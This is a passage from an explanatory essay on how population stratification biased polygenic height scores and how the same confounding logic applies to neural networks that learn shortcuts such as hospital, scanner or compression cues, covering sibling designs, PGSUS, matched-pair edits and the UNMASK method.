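Field's test changed in the same way. With GIANT weights, the rank correlation between the strength of a variant's association with height and the recent rise of its height-increasing allele was 0.078 (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁵). With UK Biobank weights, it was close to zero and no longer significant. Sohail and colleagues explain that the test was vulnerable because northern Europeans have less genetic diversity than southern Europeans, which makes alleles that are common in the north look as if they have spread recently. GIANT's errors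 made the same alleles look as if they increased height. The two tests had therefore agreed partly because both were sensitive to the same north–south differences.

### Comparing the weights

The unadjusted British analysis in the table showed no trend either. This rules out one way the UK Biobank could have been the misleading dataset, which is that its adjustment for structure had removed a real genetic difference. When Sohail and colleagues included UK Biobank participants of all ancestries and made no adjustment, the weights had the same problem as GIANT's. The British subset seems to have been cleaner mainly because its members were more alike.

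Berg and colleagues then compared the two sets of weights at 1,652 variants chosen from GIANT. The weights matched well overall, with an R² of 0.78. For each variant, the researchers compared the difference in weight (GIANT minus UK Biobank) with the difference in the allele's frequency (Britain minus Tuscany). The R² was only 0.06, but the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵. Alleles that were more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have higher weights in GIANT than in UK Biobank.

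Random error should not have made the disagreements follow geography, and real differences in the alleles' effects would not obviously have done so either. Stratification does predict this pattern, for the same reason that alleles more common on one side of Finland can look associated with height.

The choice of variants was part of the problem, since the pattern was much weaker when the researchers chose variants by their UK Biobank p-values. A variant is more likely to pass a significance threshold if bias exaggerates its estimated effect, so a list chosen from a biased GWAS contains too many such variants. Two of the early checks had re-estimated effects in new samples but kept GIANT's list of variants, which could have preserved some of the bias even if every new estimate was right.

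LD score regression, a statistical method for separating confounding from real effects, had also given false reassurance. Variants with many correlated neighbours are more likely to be near a causal variant, so real effects should show up more strongly at those variants. The method assumes that confounding affects all variants about equally. But Berg and colleagues found that frequency differences between populations are also larger at variants with many correlated neighbours. Confounding can therefore produce the same pattern as real effects.

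### How small biases add up

GIANT's researchers had adjusted for population structure, and most of their individual associations were sound. The remaining biases were tiny but, as Barton and colleagues warned, tiny biases add up across thousands of variants. To see how fast, write the estimated effect of variant j as:

β̂ⱼ = βⱼ + bⱼ + eⱼ

Here βⱼ is the true effect, bⱼ is the bias from confounding and eⱼ is random error. If dⱼ is the allele's frequency in the north minus its frequency in the south, the error in the difference between the two average scores is:

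error = 2Σdⱼbⱼ + 2Σdⱼeⱼ

The 2s are there because everyone has two copies of each chromosome. When northerners in the GWAS are taller for non-genetic reasons, bⱼ is positive for alleles that are more common in the north and negative for alleles that are less common there. This means bⱼ always has the same sign as dⱼ, so every term in the first sum is positive and the sum grows in proportion to m, the number of variants. The random errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel. If they are independent, the typical size of the second sum grows only in proportion to √m. The ratio of bias to random error therefore also grows in proportion to √m, so it is 100 times as large with 10,000 variants as with one.

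In an invented example, we count the allele that is more common in the north at each variant, and the difference in frequency is always 10 percentage points. Each estimated effect is 0.001 cm too high and has a standard error of 0.02 cm.

| Variants | Bias in the north–south difference | Typical random error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 cm | 0.004 cm | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.02 cm | 0.04 cm | 0.5 |
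| 10,000 | 2 cm | 0.4 cm | 5 |

For a single variant, the bias is a twentieth of the standard error, far too small to notice. Across 10,000 variants, these biases add up to a 2 cm difference between north and south that looks highly significant. A larger GWAS of the same kind would make this worse. Four times as many participants would halve the random error but not change the bias, so the ratio of total bias to random error would rise from 5 to 10.

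This fits the Q values in the earlier table. Adding weaker associations raised Q from 48 to 1,100 with GIANT weights, but only from 33 to 64 with UK Biobank weights. Adding variants also makes real selection easier to detect, but that should be true with both sets of weights.

The bias adds up across variants only when the comparison follows the same axis as the confounding. If we compared east with west instead, and the east–west frequency differences were unrelated to the north–south ones, the biases would have mixed signs and mostly cancel. Blanc and Berg (2024), in *Testing for differences in polygenic scores in the presence of confounding*, prove a general version of this. The expected bias in the scores is proportional to the number of variants and depends on how much population structure the GWAS sample shares with the people being scored. If they share none, the errors in the weights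 act like random noise. Researchers could therefore avoid the bias by running the GWAS in an unrelated population, but the resulting scores are usually less accurate. Alternatively, they could adjust for the axis of structure that matters for the comparison.

### Why held-out data did not reveal the problem

People held out from a GWAS share its confounding. If northerners in the example are 2 cm taller for purely non-genetic reasons, the biased weights will correctly predict that gap in the held-out people, so removing the bias would make the score less accurate in this test.

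A new sample of northern and southern Europeans would probably have the same problem, so the second dataset has to be confounded differently. The UK Biobank was useful because its British participants had a much narrower range of ancestries. Sohail and colleagues also found that the correlation between height and north–south ancestry within Britain is the reverse of that on the Continent, so any leftover bias should push the weights in the opposite direction.

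Even then, a quick comparison of the two height studies would have been reassuring. Their genetic correlation, which measures how similar their estimated effects are overall, was 0.94, because most of what GIANT had found was real and the error was too small to lower the correlation much.

### What was left of the selection signal

Barton and colleagues slightly overstated the case in 2019 when they wrote that the evidence for selection had vanished. Sohail and colleagues still found a recent rise in height-increasing alleles in Britain at 506 variants that passed the GWAS threshold, even with weights from siblings. Differences between Britain and Tuscany did not seem to explain the rise. Sohail and colleagues remained cautious because the UK Biobank may itself have some stratification.

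Later studies have found similar hints. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022) repeated Field's test with more sibling data and found a correlation of 0.012 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.020). Ordinary GWAS estimates gave 0.022. *Converging evidence of positive selection at height-associated loci in Europe* (Hivert, Wainschtein and colleagues, 2026) also reports selection at height variants, using family data and allele frequencies from 13 populations.

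A related test using ancient DNA had a more negative result. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) used DNA from 15,836 ancient people to test whether height scores had changed steadily over time. The trend had a p-value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹ without a correction for population structure, and 0.21 with it. This doesn't rule out selection in one region or period, but it again shows that population structure can produce a very strong false signal.

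Weak selection on some height variants seems plausible, but the original claim that strong selection explains why northern Europeans are taller no longer has good support. Others have since developed more general checks, including the one in *A Litmus Test for Confounding in Polygenic Scores* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2025).

### What differences in average score can show

Yair and Coop's work on stabilising selection showed that two groups can have different average scores even when their true genetic averages are nearly the same. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (Kleman, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons for this besides stratification. A GWAS finds only some of the variants that affect a trait, and the rest may differ between groups in the opposite direction. The variants it finds may also be better proxies for causal variants in one group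 than in another.

Kleman and colleagues explain that, contrary to a common argument, groups can differ in allele frequencies for a heritable trait without differing in their genetic averages for it. Suppose two alleles each add 1 cm to height. If one is 20 percentage points more common in the north and the other is 20 points more common in the south, their effects cancel out. In their simulations of two populations 1,000 generations after a split, the amount of genetic variation due to frequency differences was unrelated to the difference in genetic averages.

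Some researchers adjust scores so that every ancestry group has the same average. This removes true differences along with false ones. When Kleman and colleagues applied a standard adjustment to a score for skin pigmentation, it removed all the differences between groups, even though genetic differences between populations are well established for that trait. Neither the raw nor the adjusted averages can therefore show whether groups differ genetically.

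Researchers can't raise groups of people in identical conditions, as they can with strains of plants or animals. A difference in average scores between groups is more credible if it persists when the weights come from family data, or from a GWAS whose population structure is unrelated to the comparison. Even then, the difference would be evidence only about the variants in the score and would not show how much of an observed difference in the trait is genetic.

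### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

The pneumonia network described earlier failed for much the same reason as the height scores. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained it on scans from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the scans from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network ranked a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it 93% of the time on held-out scans from these two systems, but only 82% of the time on scans from a third system. A similar network correctly identified which of the two original systems a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time.

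The researchers then varied the confounding. When they selected scans so that pneumonia was equally common at both training sites, the network did about as well at the third site as on held-out scans. When they strengthened the confounding by making pneumonia ten times as common at one site as at the other, performance improved on held-out scans but not at the third site.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 had the same weakness. Researchers had often taken scans of people with the disease from one collection and scans of people without it from another, so anything that identified the collection also predicted the diagnosis. The networks looked accurate on held-out scans but failed at new hospitals.

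### Networks that recognise the camera

In those cases, a person might have spotted the problem by checking where the scans came from. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied cues that are much harder to notice. Different cameras and image settings leave faint traces in a photograph's pixels. People also tend to photograph different subjects in different ways. In a large collection of captioned web images, football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A network can therefore use traces of the camera settings to help guess the subject.

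The researchers tested this with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They chose 22 compression settings and assigned one to each class of object. For each version of the collection, they recompressed a chosen share of the images with the setting for their class and the rest with a random one. They then trained a network on each version. As the link between compression and class became stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same link. On the original test images, weak links made no noticeable difference, but strong ones lowered accuracy.

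The link between compression and class in ImageNet is very weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, compression settings were easier to read from the representations of a network trained on the original images than from those of a network trained on images with random compression settings.

Stojnić and colleagues also measured whether compression interfered with recognising objects. They classified each test image by finding the most similar training images. In one version of the test, training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. The other version reversed this. A network that ignored compression would do equally well in both. The gap between the two results grew as the link in the training data became stronger.

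The same thing happened with camera settings. The researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned images in which the strength of the link between settings and subject was 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396. The type of camera interfered most with networks trained on the set with the strongest link, and these networks were also the worst at recognising objects.

These experiments are good evidence that networks pick up such cues when the cues help in training, but weaker evidence that the cues do much harm in ordinary use, because the clearest losses came from correlations that the researchers had strengthened. The height scores are still a reason not to dismiss weak correlations. Like those scores, a network combines many small signals, and if enough of them reflect the same camera or hospital, their combined effect could be large.

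### Applying the height check to a network

Machine-learning researchers already test networks on data from new sources. They less often estimate the weights again and look for a pattern in the differences, as Berg and colleagues did next. This is harder with networks, because retraining can change every feature, so the old and new weights may no longer correspond.

One way round this is to keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer, which combines the features into an answer. Developers could do this once with each of two datasets, and the weights would then refer to the same features. In an invented example, hospitals with old scanners have more pneumonia patients in the first dataset and fewer in the second:

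| Feature | Weight, first dataset | Weight, second dataset | Difference | Correlation with old scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patch in the lung | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Grainy texture | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Sharp edges | −0.10 | 0.06 | −0.16 | −0.4 |

The two sets of weights are similar overall, with a correlation of 0.93, but their differences closely follow the last column. This suggests that the last two features are proxies for the scanner. The first two features have nearly the same weights in both datasets, so the developers have more reason to trust those features.

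The second dataset can be quite unlike the first. Akbari and colleagues checked their results on ancient Europeans and their neighbours with weights from East Asian GWAS for 31 traits, because population structure in East Asia is unrelated to structure in Europe. Across those traits, the evidence for selection from the two sets of weights correlated at 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the method. Shared confounding could not easily explain that agreement.

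The check also has limits. Developers need some idea of what the confounder is before they can fill in the last column, and the check will miss a confounder that is the same in both datasets. Retraining the last layer can't restore information that earlier layers have discarded. If a network learned to recognise cameras at the expense of objects, as some of those trained by Stojnić and colleagues seem to have done, new weights on its existing features will fix only part of the problem.

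## Comparing siblings, and comparing matched inputs

Geneticists could check the height scores because they had a second large dataset with different confounding. Such a dataset often doesn't exist, but geneticists can also compare siblings, because chance decides which of their parents' alleles each sibling inherits. Researchers who work on neural networks can try a similar check with matched pairs, which are inputs that differ only in the feature being tested.

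### Why inheritance works like an experiment

If a mother has one A and one G at some variant, each of her children has a 50% chance of inheriting the G from her. Where the family lives, what it eats and how much it earns don't affect those odds. If the children who get the G grow taller on average than those who get the A, then the G, or something near it on the chromosome, makes people taller. The allele the mother did not pass on is a good control, because it differs from the one she passed on only in that the child did not receive it.

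Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, used this fact by adding the parents' allele counts to the GWAS regression. Here is a simplified version, in which mothers' and fathers' alleles have the same coefficient:

y = μ + δx + α(x_m + x_f) + e

The child has x copies of the allele, the mother x_m and the father x_f. The coefficient δ is the direct genetic effect, the effect of a person's own alleles on their trait.

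Each parent has two alleles and passes on one. Let T be the number of copies that the child received and U the number that the parents kept. Then x is T and the parents' total is T + U, so the equation becomes:

y = μ + (δ + α)T + αU + e

An ordinary GWAS measures only T. If the parents paired up at random, T and U are uncorrelated, and leaving U out does not change the slope on T. The slope from an ordinary GWAS, which Tan and colleagues call the population effect, is therefore:

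β = δ + α

The population effect is the direct effect plus the coefficient on untransmitted alleles. If each transmitted copy of an allele is associated with 0.05 extra years of schooling and each untransmitted copy with 0.02, the direct effect is 0.03 years. An ordinary GWAS would estimate 0.05, overstating the direct effect by two-thirds.

An allele that a child never received cannot act in the child's body, so its association with the child's trait needs another explanation. One is stratification, and another may be an indirect genetic effect, where the parents' alleles influence, for example, their own education, which changes how they bring up the child. Assortative mating, the tendency of similar people to have children together, also contributes. If tall women tend to have children with tall men, mothers who carry a height-increasing allele, even one they don't pass on, tend to have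 children with men who pass on others. After many generations, the population effect settles at δ/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the parents' direct genetic values, so with r = 0.1 every effect looks 11% too large.

Many studies have no DNA from the parents and compare siblings instead. If one sibling has two copies of an allele and the other has one, their average is 1.5, and they deviate from it by +0.5 and −0.5. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* put both the average and the deviation into the regression:

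y = μ + β_W(x − x̄) + β_B x̄ + e

The family average x̄ absorbs whatever the siblings have in common, and the slope on the deviation, β_W, estimates the direct effect.

Researchers can also use families to test a finished score. Children's scores should equal the mean of their parents' scores on average, even if the score is confounded. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues, 2026) compared 527 unusually tall seven-year-olds from a large Norwegian study with their parents. The children's height scores were higher on average than the means of their parents' scores. Confounding alone would not produce this excess, because it would raise the parents' scores as well. Among 618 children with many symptoms of depression, no score tested showed a clear excess.

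### How much of the signal is direct

The sibling study covered 25 traits in 178,076 people from 77,832 families. For each trait, it measured how much weaker the association between a score and the trait became within families:

within-sibling attenuation = 1 − (slope between siblings) / (slope between unrelated people)

Attenuation was 47% for educational attainment, 22% for cognitive ability and 10% for height. For most of the other traits, including body mass index and blood pressure, there was little evidence of any. (*Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy* uses a similar measure to judge methods of adjusting a GWAS for population structure.)

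Tan and colleagues analysed 34 traits in 17 cohorts, 16 of European ancestry and one Chinese, and had enough European data to study 30 of the traits in detail. They estimated the genome-wide correlation between direct and population effects, which can reveal bias that attenuation can miss. If assortative mating makes every effect 11% too large, the correlation is still 1. Stratification lowers it, because the bias it adds to an allele's estimated effect is largely unrelated to the allele's direct effect.

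The correlation was below 1 for 27 of the 30 traits, and the other three did not allow an estimate. For educational attainment it was 0.69. Tan and colleagues also estimated the share of the variation in population effects that is unrelated to direct effects:

| Trait | Within-sibling attenuation (sibling study) | Share of population effects unrelated to direct effects (Tan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
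| Height | 10% | 11% |
| Body mass index | Little evidence of any | 10% |
| Educational attainment | 47% | 48% |
| Depressive symptoms | 50% | 59% |

The two columns are similar partly by coincidence, since they measure different things. Tan and colleagues found that population effects were smaller than direct effects on average for ten traits, including cognitive performance and household income. They think one reason may be that volunteers for genetic studies are not typical of the population. Attenuation can therefore be near zero or negative even when there is substantial confounding.

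The percentages in the last column also cover the whole genome. Most variants have little or no direct effect, so a small bias can make up much of what a GWAS measures. Tan and colleagues expect confounding to be a much smaller share of the signal at the variants with the strongest associations. This is more reassuring for biologists looking for genes than for anyone using a score with hundreds of thousands of weak associations.

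### A disputed case

These estimates can be uncertain, and those for cognitive ability differ between studies. In the sibling study, the heritability estimate fell from 0.24 to 0.14 when it was based on differences between siblings. Tan and colleagues found almost no difference, with estimates of 0.186 from population effects and 0.188 from direct effects.

*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) also reports little attenuation. It tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank who had taken a short reasoning test. A one-standard-deviation difference in the score went with a difference of 0.406 standard deviations in test results among unrelated people and 0.355 between siblings, an attenuation of 12%. In 736 pairs of American children, the estimated attenuation was 4%, but with so few pairs the true figure could easily be 25% or zero.

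Everyone who wrote the paper works for Herasight and holds equity in it, and the company funded the research. The main score is part of a commercial product, and other researchers cannot reproduce it because the published paper does not fully describe how the company built the score. However, the paper also compares it with a score based on published data and reports similar conclusions.

The 12% and the sibling study's 22% could both be right, because their 95% intervals overlap (about 3% to 22% and 6% to 37%). The company also left educational attainment out of the data for its score because earlier work had shown that it predicts less well within families, so a low figure for this score does not contradict the high attenuation for scores built on education.

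### Finding the axis on which a score is confounded

Attenuation is a single number, so it doesn't show the direction of confounding, which for the height scores ran from south to north. Smith and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes PGSUS, a method that looks for confounding along each axis of ancestry separately. It needs ordinary GWAS weights for a score, sibling estimates for the same variants, and the principal components of the people to be scored.

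The method starts by writing the variance of the score as a sum over the components:

variance of score = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ · b)²

Here λᵢ is the amount of genetic variation along component i, vᵢ lists how much each variant contributes to that component, and b lists each variant's weight in the score. The dot product multiplies each variant's contribution by its weight and adds up the results. The total is large if the weights tend to push the score in one direction along that component.

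PGSUS then treats each GWAS weight as the sum of a direct effect d, a confounded part s, and random error. Without the error, each component's share of the variance is:

λᵢ(vᵢ · d)² + λᵢ(vᵢ · s)² + 2λᵢ(vᵢ · d)(vᵢ · s)

The three terms are the direct part, the confounded part and their covariance. The sibling estimates give vᵢ · d, and subtracting them from the GWAS weights gives vᵢ · s.

For example, suppose the score has a total variance of 1 and one component has λ = 4. The projection onto this component is 0.3 with the GWAS weights and 0.1 with the sibling estimates, so confounding accounts for the remaining 0.2. The component then contributes 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 through direct effects, 4 × 0.2² = 0.16 through confounding, and 2 × 4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16 through their covariance. In real data, random errors would add to these variances when squared, so PGSUS subtracts the amount that the standard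 errors predict.

Smith and colleagues first tried the method on the 2014 GIANT height study, where they knew what it should find. In a score that used variants regardless of their p-values, the confounded part on the north–south axis of Europe equalled 37% of the score's variance. In a score that used only variants with p-values below 0.001, it equalled 2.9%. This fits the earlier finding that tiny biases add up over many weak associations. Removing the confounding would not necessarily reduce the variance by 37%, because the change also depends on the covariance between the confounded part and the rest of the score, which can be negative.

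The method gave more surprising results for scores built in the UK Biobank. In a score for lung capacity, the confounded part on the main axis of European ancestry equalled about a third of the variance. People's positions on that axis were correlated with how much they had smoked and their years of education, which may explain the confounding. A score for body mass index showed no confounding along the leading axes within Europe, but did show some on the main axis of a worldwide sample. Weights that are safe for comparing Spaniards with Finns can therefore still mislead when either group is compared with people in Asia.

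Nine of the 17 UK Biobank scores had significant confounding on at least one of the first six European axes, but Smith and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. With six tests per score at the 5% level, chance alone would produce four or five such scores, so perhaps half of the nine findings are real.

PGSUS also rescales the sibling estimates first, which removes any tendency for GWAS estimates to be larger across all axes. The rescaling factor was above 8 for both height and years of schooling. Attenuation of 10% and 47% could not explain factors that large, so they probably come mostly from technical causes. Smith and colleagues mention different units of measurement and the exaggeration that results from choosing variants because they had large estimates. The rescaling would also remove real confounding that inflates all effects equally, so PGSUS cannot rule out that kind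 of confounding.

### What family comparisons miss

The main practical problem with family studies is low statistical power, because under random mating only half of the genetic variation is within families. In the Norwegian data, Corfield and colleagues found that adjusting for the parents' alleles made standard errors 38% larger, so a family study needs about 1.9 times as many children for the same precision. Their ordinary GWAS found 98 variants for height and 26 for educational achievement, but only five of the height variants and one of the educational achievement variants remained significant in the family analysis.

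Most of the 93 height variants that lost significance in the family analysis are probably real. Known height variants kept 89% of their effect in that analysis, but standard errors were 1.38 times as large, so a typical estimate was only about 64% as many standard errors from zero as before (0.89/1.38 ≈ 0.64). To remain significant, a typical variant would have needed to start about 8.5 standard errors from zero instead of the usual 5.5.

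Low power also makes scores less predictive. Tan and colleagues built two scores for educational attainment from the same families. The score weighted by population effects explained 5.3% of the variation in new people, and the score weighted by direct effects explained 1.8%. Some of the difference came from confounding in the population effects, and some came from noise in the estimates of direct effects. A common compromise is to choose variants using a large GWAS and then re-estimate their effects in siblings. *Demographic history mediates the effect of stratification on polygenic scores* reports that stratification can still bias the resulting scores.

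Siblings can also influence each other. If each copy of an allele changes a person's own trait by δ and their sibling's by η, the difference between two siblings is:

y₁ − y₂ = (δx₁ + ηx₂) − (δx₂ + ηx₁) = (δ − η)(x₁ − x₂)

If a score's direct effect (δ) is 1 and the effect of a sibling's score (η) is 0.2, a sibling comparison gives δ − η = 0.8. If siblings react against each other, η is negative and the comparison gives more than 1. *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis* (Fletcher, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested sibling comparisons with simulations and data on families of four. The comparisons generally failed to recover a score's direct effect when relatives' genes also mattered. Adding the parents' DNA to the analysis helps correct this.

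Some genetic confounding remains even without such influences. Veller and Coop explain this using parents who carry two different alleles at each of two places on the same chromosome. Suppose allele M at one place has no effect, allele H at the other adds 1 cm to height, and the two places separate in 10% of transmissions. If a parent has M and H on the same copy of the chromosome, 90% of the children who get M also get H, compared with 10% of those who don't, so M appears to add 0.8 cm. If the parent has M and H on opposite copies, M appears to subtract 0.8 cm.

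The two arrangements cancel out if they are equally common, but population structure and assortative mating can make one more common. Veller and Coop expect the remaining bias to be small for most single variants in humans, but small biases can add up in a score, as they did in the height scores.

Only parents with two different alleles provide information in a family study, because a parent with two identical alleles passes on the same one every time. If an allele's effect varies between families, the estimate may not apply to everyone. *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* (Veller et al., 2024) examines this problem in detail.

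Finally, family comparisons cannot detect proxies, as the earlier worked example of a neighbouring variant showed.

### Making matched pairs for a network

For a network, a matched pair usually comes from a contrastive test, such as changing one word in a review. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, note that researchers used to make these pairs with templates or by asking people to rewrite examples, and that language models now do much of this work. Templates are quick, but they sometimes produce nonsense because they replace words without regard to context.

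With images, one can cover the metal token on an X-ray or replace the grass behind a cow with sand, but the edit itself can affect the network's output. Cutting out a cow leaves an unnatural outline, and saving the new image may change its compression. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks can detect an image's compression. A sensible control is to cut out the cow, paste it back onto the original grass, and save the image in the same way. Only a change in output beyond the control's should count as a response to the sand.

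### An automated search for shortcuts

Someone has to suspect a feature before they can test it with edits. UNMASK automates that step for text classifiers. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that should not matter, such as "the second sentence contains *never*, *no* or *not*". The model writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any input.

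Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The system made 625 proposals, of which 172 were left after it repaired or discarded faulty programs and merged duplicates. It then looked for patterns that occurred with one of the labels more often than expected by chance, first in one part of the data and again in another, and kept the ten best.

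A correlation in the data does not prove that a network uses it, so the next steps tested two trained networks, BERT and RoBERTa. The system first checked whether each network still favoured a pattern's usual label in examples where that label was wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The short program checked that the pattern was gone, and a different language model judged whether the answer was the same. Rejected edits went back for another attempt.

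The system counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the network's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. Here are five of the ten patterns:

| Pattern | Label it suggests | Average drop for BERT, in points | Used by BERT? | Used by RoBERTa? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences have more than two words in common | Follows | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
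| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradicts | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 7.4 | No | No |

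BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The pattern in the last row had the strongest association with its label in the data, but it failed the test on both networks. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that networks don't always rely on strong correlations. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example. BERT's average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for some patterns that passed, and the pattern appears in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few cases for the drop to reach significance.

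Faulty edits could also explain some of the drops. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the right answer. If the other 6% changed it and BERT responded correctly, those edits could lower its average probability by up to 6 points, close to the smallest drops in the table. However, RoBERTa is more accurate, so it should have responded to faulty edits at least as strongly, and its average probability fell by less than 3 points for the patterns that only BERT used. Faulty edits therefore do not seem to explain most of the result.

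### When a response to an edit is a fault

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested networks that detect toxic comments, where all ten patterns passed. Removing words about religion lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 43 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by about 67. These figures are upper limits for any one pattern, because the edits often removed several at once.

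The religious words look like a real shortcut, since mentioning a religion does not make a comment toxic. Insults are much less clearly a shortcut, because they are a large part of what makes comments toxic, and it is hard to imagine removing them from a comment and leaving it just as offensive. The procedure does not distinguish between the two patterns, so a person still has to decide which response is wrong.

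Film reviews gave the opposite result. The system found words such as "superb" that strongly predicted whether a review was positive, but none of the 13 patterns it could test passed. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words are relevant to the task. The edits also had to keep the review's sentiment, so they would have replaced "superb" with other praise. The stable output shows that BERT treats the new wording like the old, as it should, but not that words of praise have no effect on its output.

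The patterns also helped correct the networks. On sentence pairs designed to make networks that rely on shared words fail, the best method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%. For toxic comment detection, the researchers measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight groups of people. Retraining only BERT's last layer, on data balanced with the discovered patterns, raised the lowest of these accuracies from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. No correction method was best on both tasks.

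### Random inheritance and designed edits

Besides separating features that occur together, editing an input lets it serve as its own control. This avoids the noise that other differences between siblings add to family comparisons. Unlike sibling pairs, edited pairs can also be made in whatever number researchers' resources allow.

A sibling comparison shows whether an allele affects a trait, while editing an input shows whether a feature affects a network's output. There is no need to run the second test on a polygenic score, because its weights already give each allele's effect on the score.

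Inheritance is also random, so it balances every cause that is not on the same stretch of chromosome, including causes nobody has thought of. An edit keeps constant only what the editor remembers to keep constant. For example, removing a negation from a sentence may also shorten it and change how many words it shares with its partner, and BERT used both length and word overlap.

Researchers could bring some randomness back by tossing a coin for each feature. For an X-ray, one toss could decide whether to cover the token, another whether to add grain, and a third whether to sharpen the edges. After many scans, a regression of the output on the three choices would estimate the effect of each separately, because the tosses make them uncorrelated. This would still miss any feature the researchers had not listed. UNMASK's list is longer than most, but it contains only patterns that a short program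 can recognise, which excludes things like tone and topic. In a family study, by contrast, researchers can test every measured variant without first suspecting any of them.

### Within-sibling attenuation for a network

A closer equivalent of the sibling test would use real pairs with real outcomes. Instead of suspecting a feature, developers would need to suspect only a source of confounding, such as the hospital. They could then compare how well the network's predictions track outcomes among all scans and between scans from the same hospital:

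within-pair attenuation = 1 − (slope within matched pairs) / (slope among all inputs)

Each slope comes from regressing the actual outcome on the network's prediction. Within pairs, the regression uses the differences in outcome and prediction.

Suppose a network predicts the severity of a patient's pneumonia from a chest scan. Half of the training scans come from hospital A and half from hospital B, where patients are on average 4 points worse for reasons that don't show on a scan. A metal token is visible on 25% of A's scans and 75% of B's. The network adds up the signs of disease in the lungs, which have the same distribution at both hospitals, and then adds 2 points if the token is visible. Adding 2 points is the best adjustment for the token on the training data, because patients with the token on their scans are on average 2 points worse than those without it.

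| | All scans | Scans from the same hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of predictions due to the lungs | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Variance of predictions due to the token | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Covariance of the lung part with severity | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Covariance of the token part with severity | 1.00 | 0 |
| Slope (total covariance / total variance) | 3.25/3.25 = 1 | 2.25/3.00 = 0.75 |

Among all scans, the network looks perfectly calibrated, since a prediction 1 point higher goes with severity 1 point higher on average. Between two scans from the same hospital, a prediction 1 point higher goes with severity only 0.75 points higher, an attenuation of 25%. This happens because the token still affects predictions within a hospital but gives no information about the patient there.

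From that figure, the developers would learn that something connected with the hospital is inflating the network's performance, but not what it is. They could then look for it by editing the inputs. Covering the token would lower predictions by 2 points for patients whose condition had not changed. If the developers removed the token's influence and measured again, attenuation should be zero. If it were not, they would know to look for another cue.

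Like the sibling test, this test does not detect proxies. Low attenuation can also be misleading. If the token were on every scan from B and none from A, the network would add 4 points for it, but two scans from the same hospital would always match on the token. The slope would be 1 both within hospitals and overall, so attenuation would be zero even though the network relied heavily on the token. This is less of a problem in families, because siblings usually differ at many of the variants in a score. For networks, developers would need to cover the token even when the matched pairs show little or no attenuation.

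## Adjusting for population structure, and removing group information from a network

Sibling comparisons can reveal confounding in a score, but few datasets contain enough siblings to build an accurate score from them alone. Geneticists therefore usually start with an ordinary GWAS and adjust the regression for each participant's ancestry. Machine-learning researchers similarly try to remove information about the hospital or image background from a network. Both corrections can leave some confounding in place and can also remove useful signal.

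### Principal components as covariates

The most common adjustment adds each person's positions on the first J principal components to the GWAS regression:

y = μ + βx + ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + … + ω_J u_J + e

Here u₁ is the person's position on the first component, and ω₁ is the trait's slope along it. The estimated effect of the allele is the same as if we subtracted what the components predict from both the trait and the allele count, then regressed what remains of the trait on what remains of the allele count.

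In the earlier diet example, an allele with no effect on the trait had a slope of 0.6 because it was more common in the south, where people averaged higher on the trait. If a component separates the two regions perfectly, adding it to the regression lowers the slope to zero. If it captures only 80% of the variation in region, the slope falls to about 0.17, which is more than a quarter of the original bias.

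The adjustment assumes that the chosen components capture the confounding and that the trait changes linearly with each one. The researcher must also choose J, the number of components. The UK Biobank supplies 40, and many studies use the first 16.

### Mixed models

A linear mixed model replaces the list of components with one extra term, g, for each person:

y = μ + βx + g + e

covariance of gᵢ and gₖ = σ²Kᵢₖ

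Kᵢₖ = (1/m) Σ (xᵢⱼ − 2pⱼ)(xₖⱼ − 2pⱼ) / [2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

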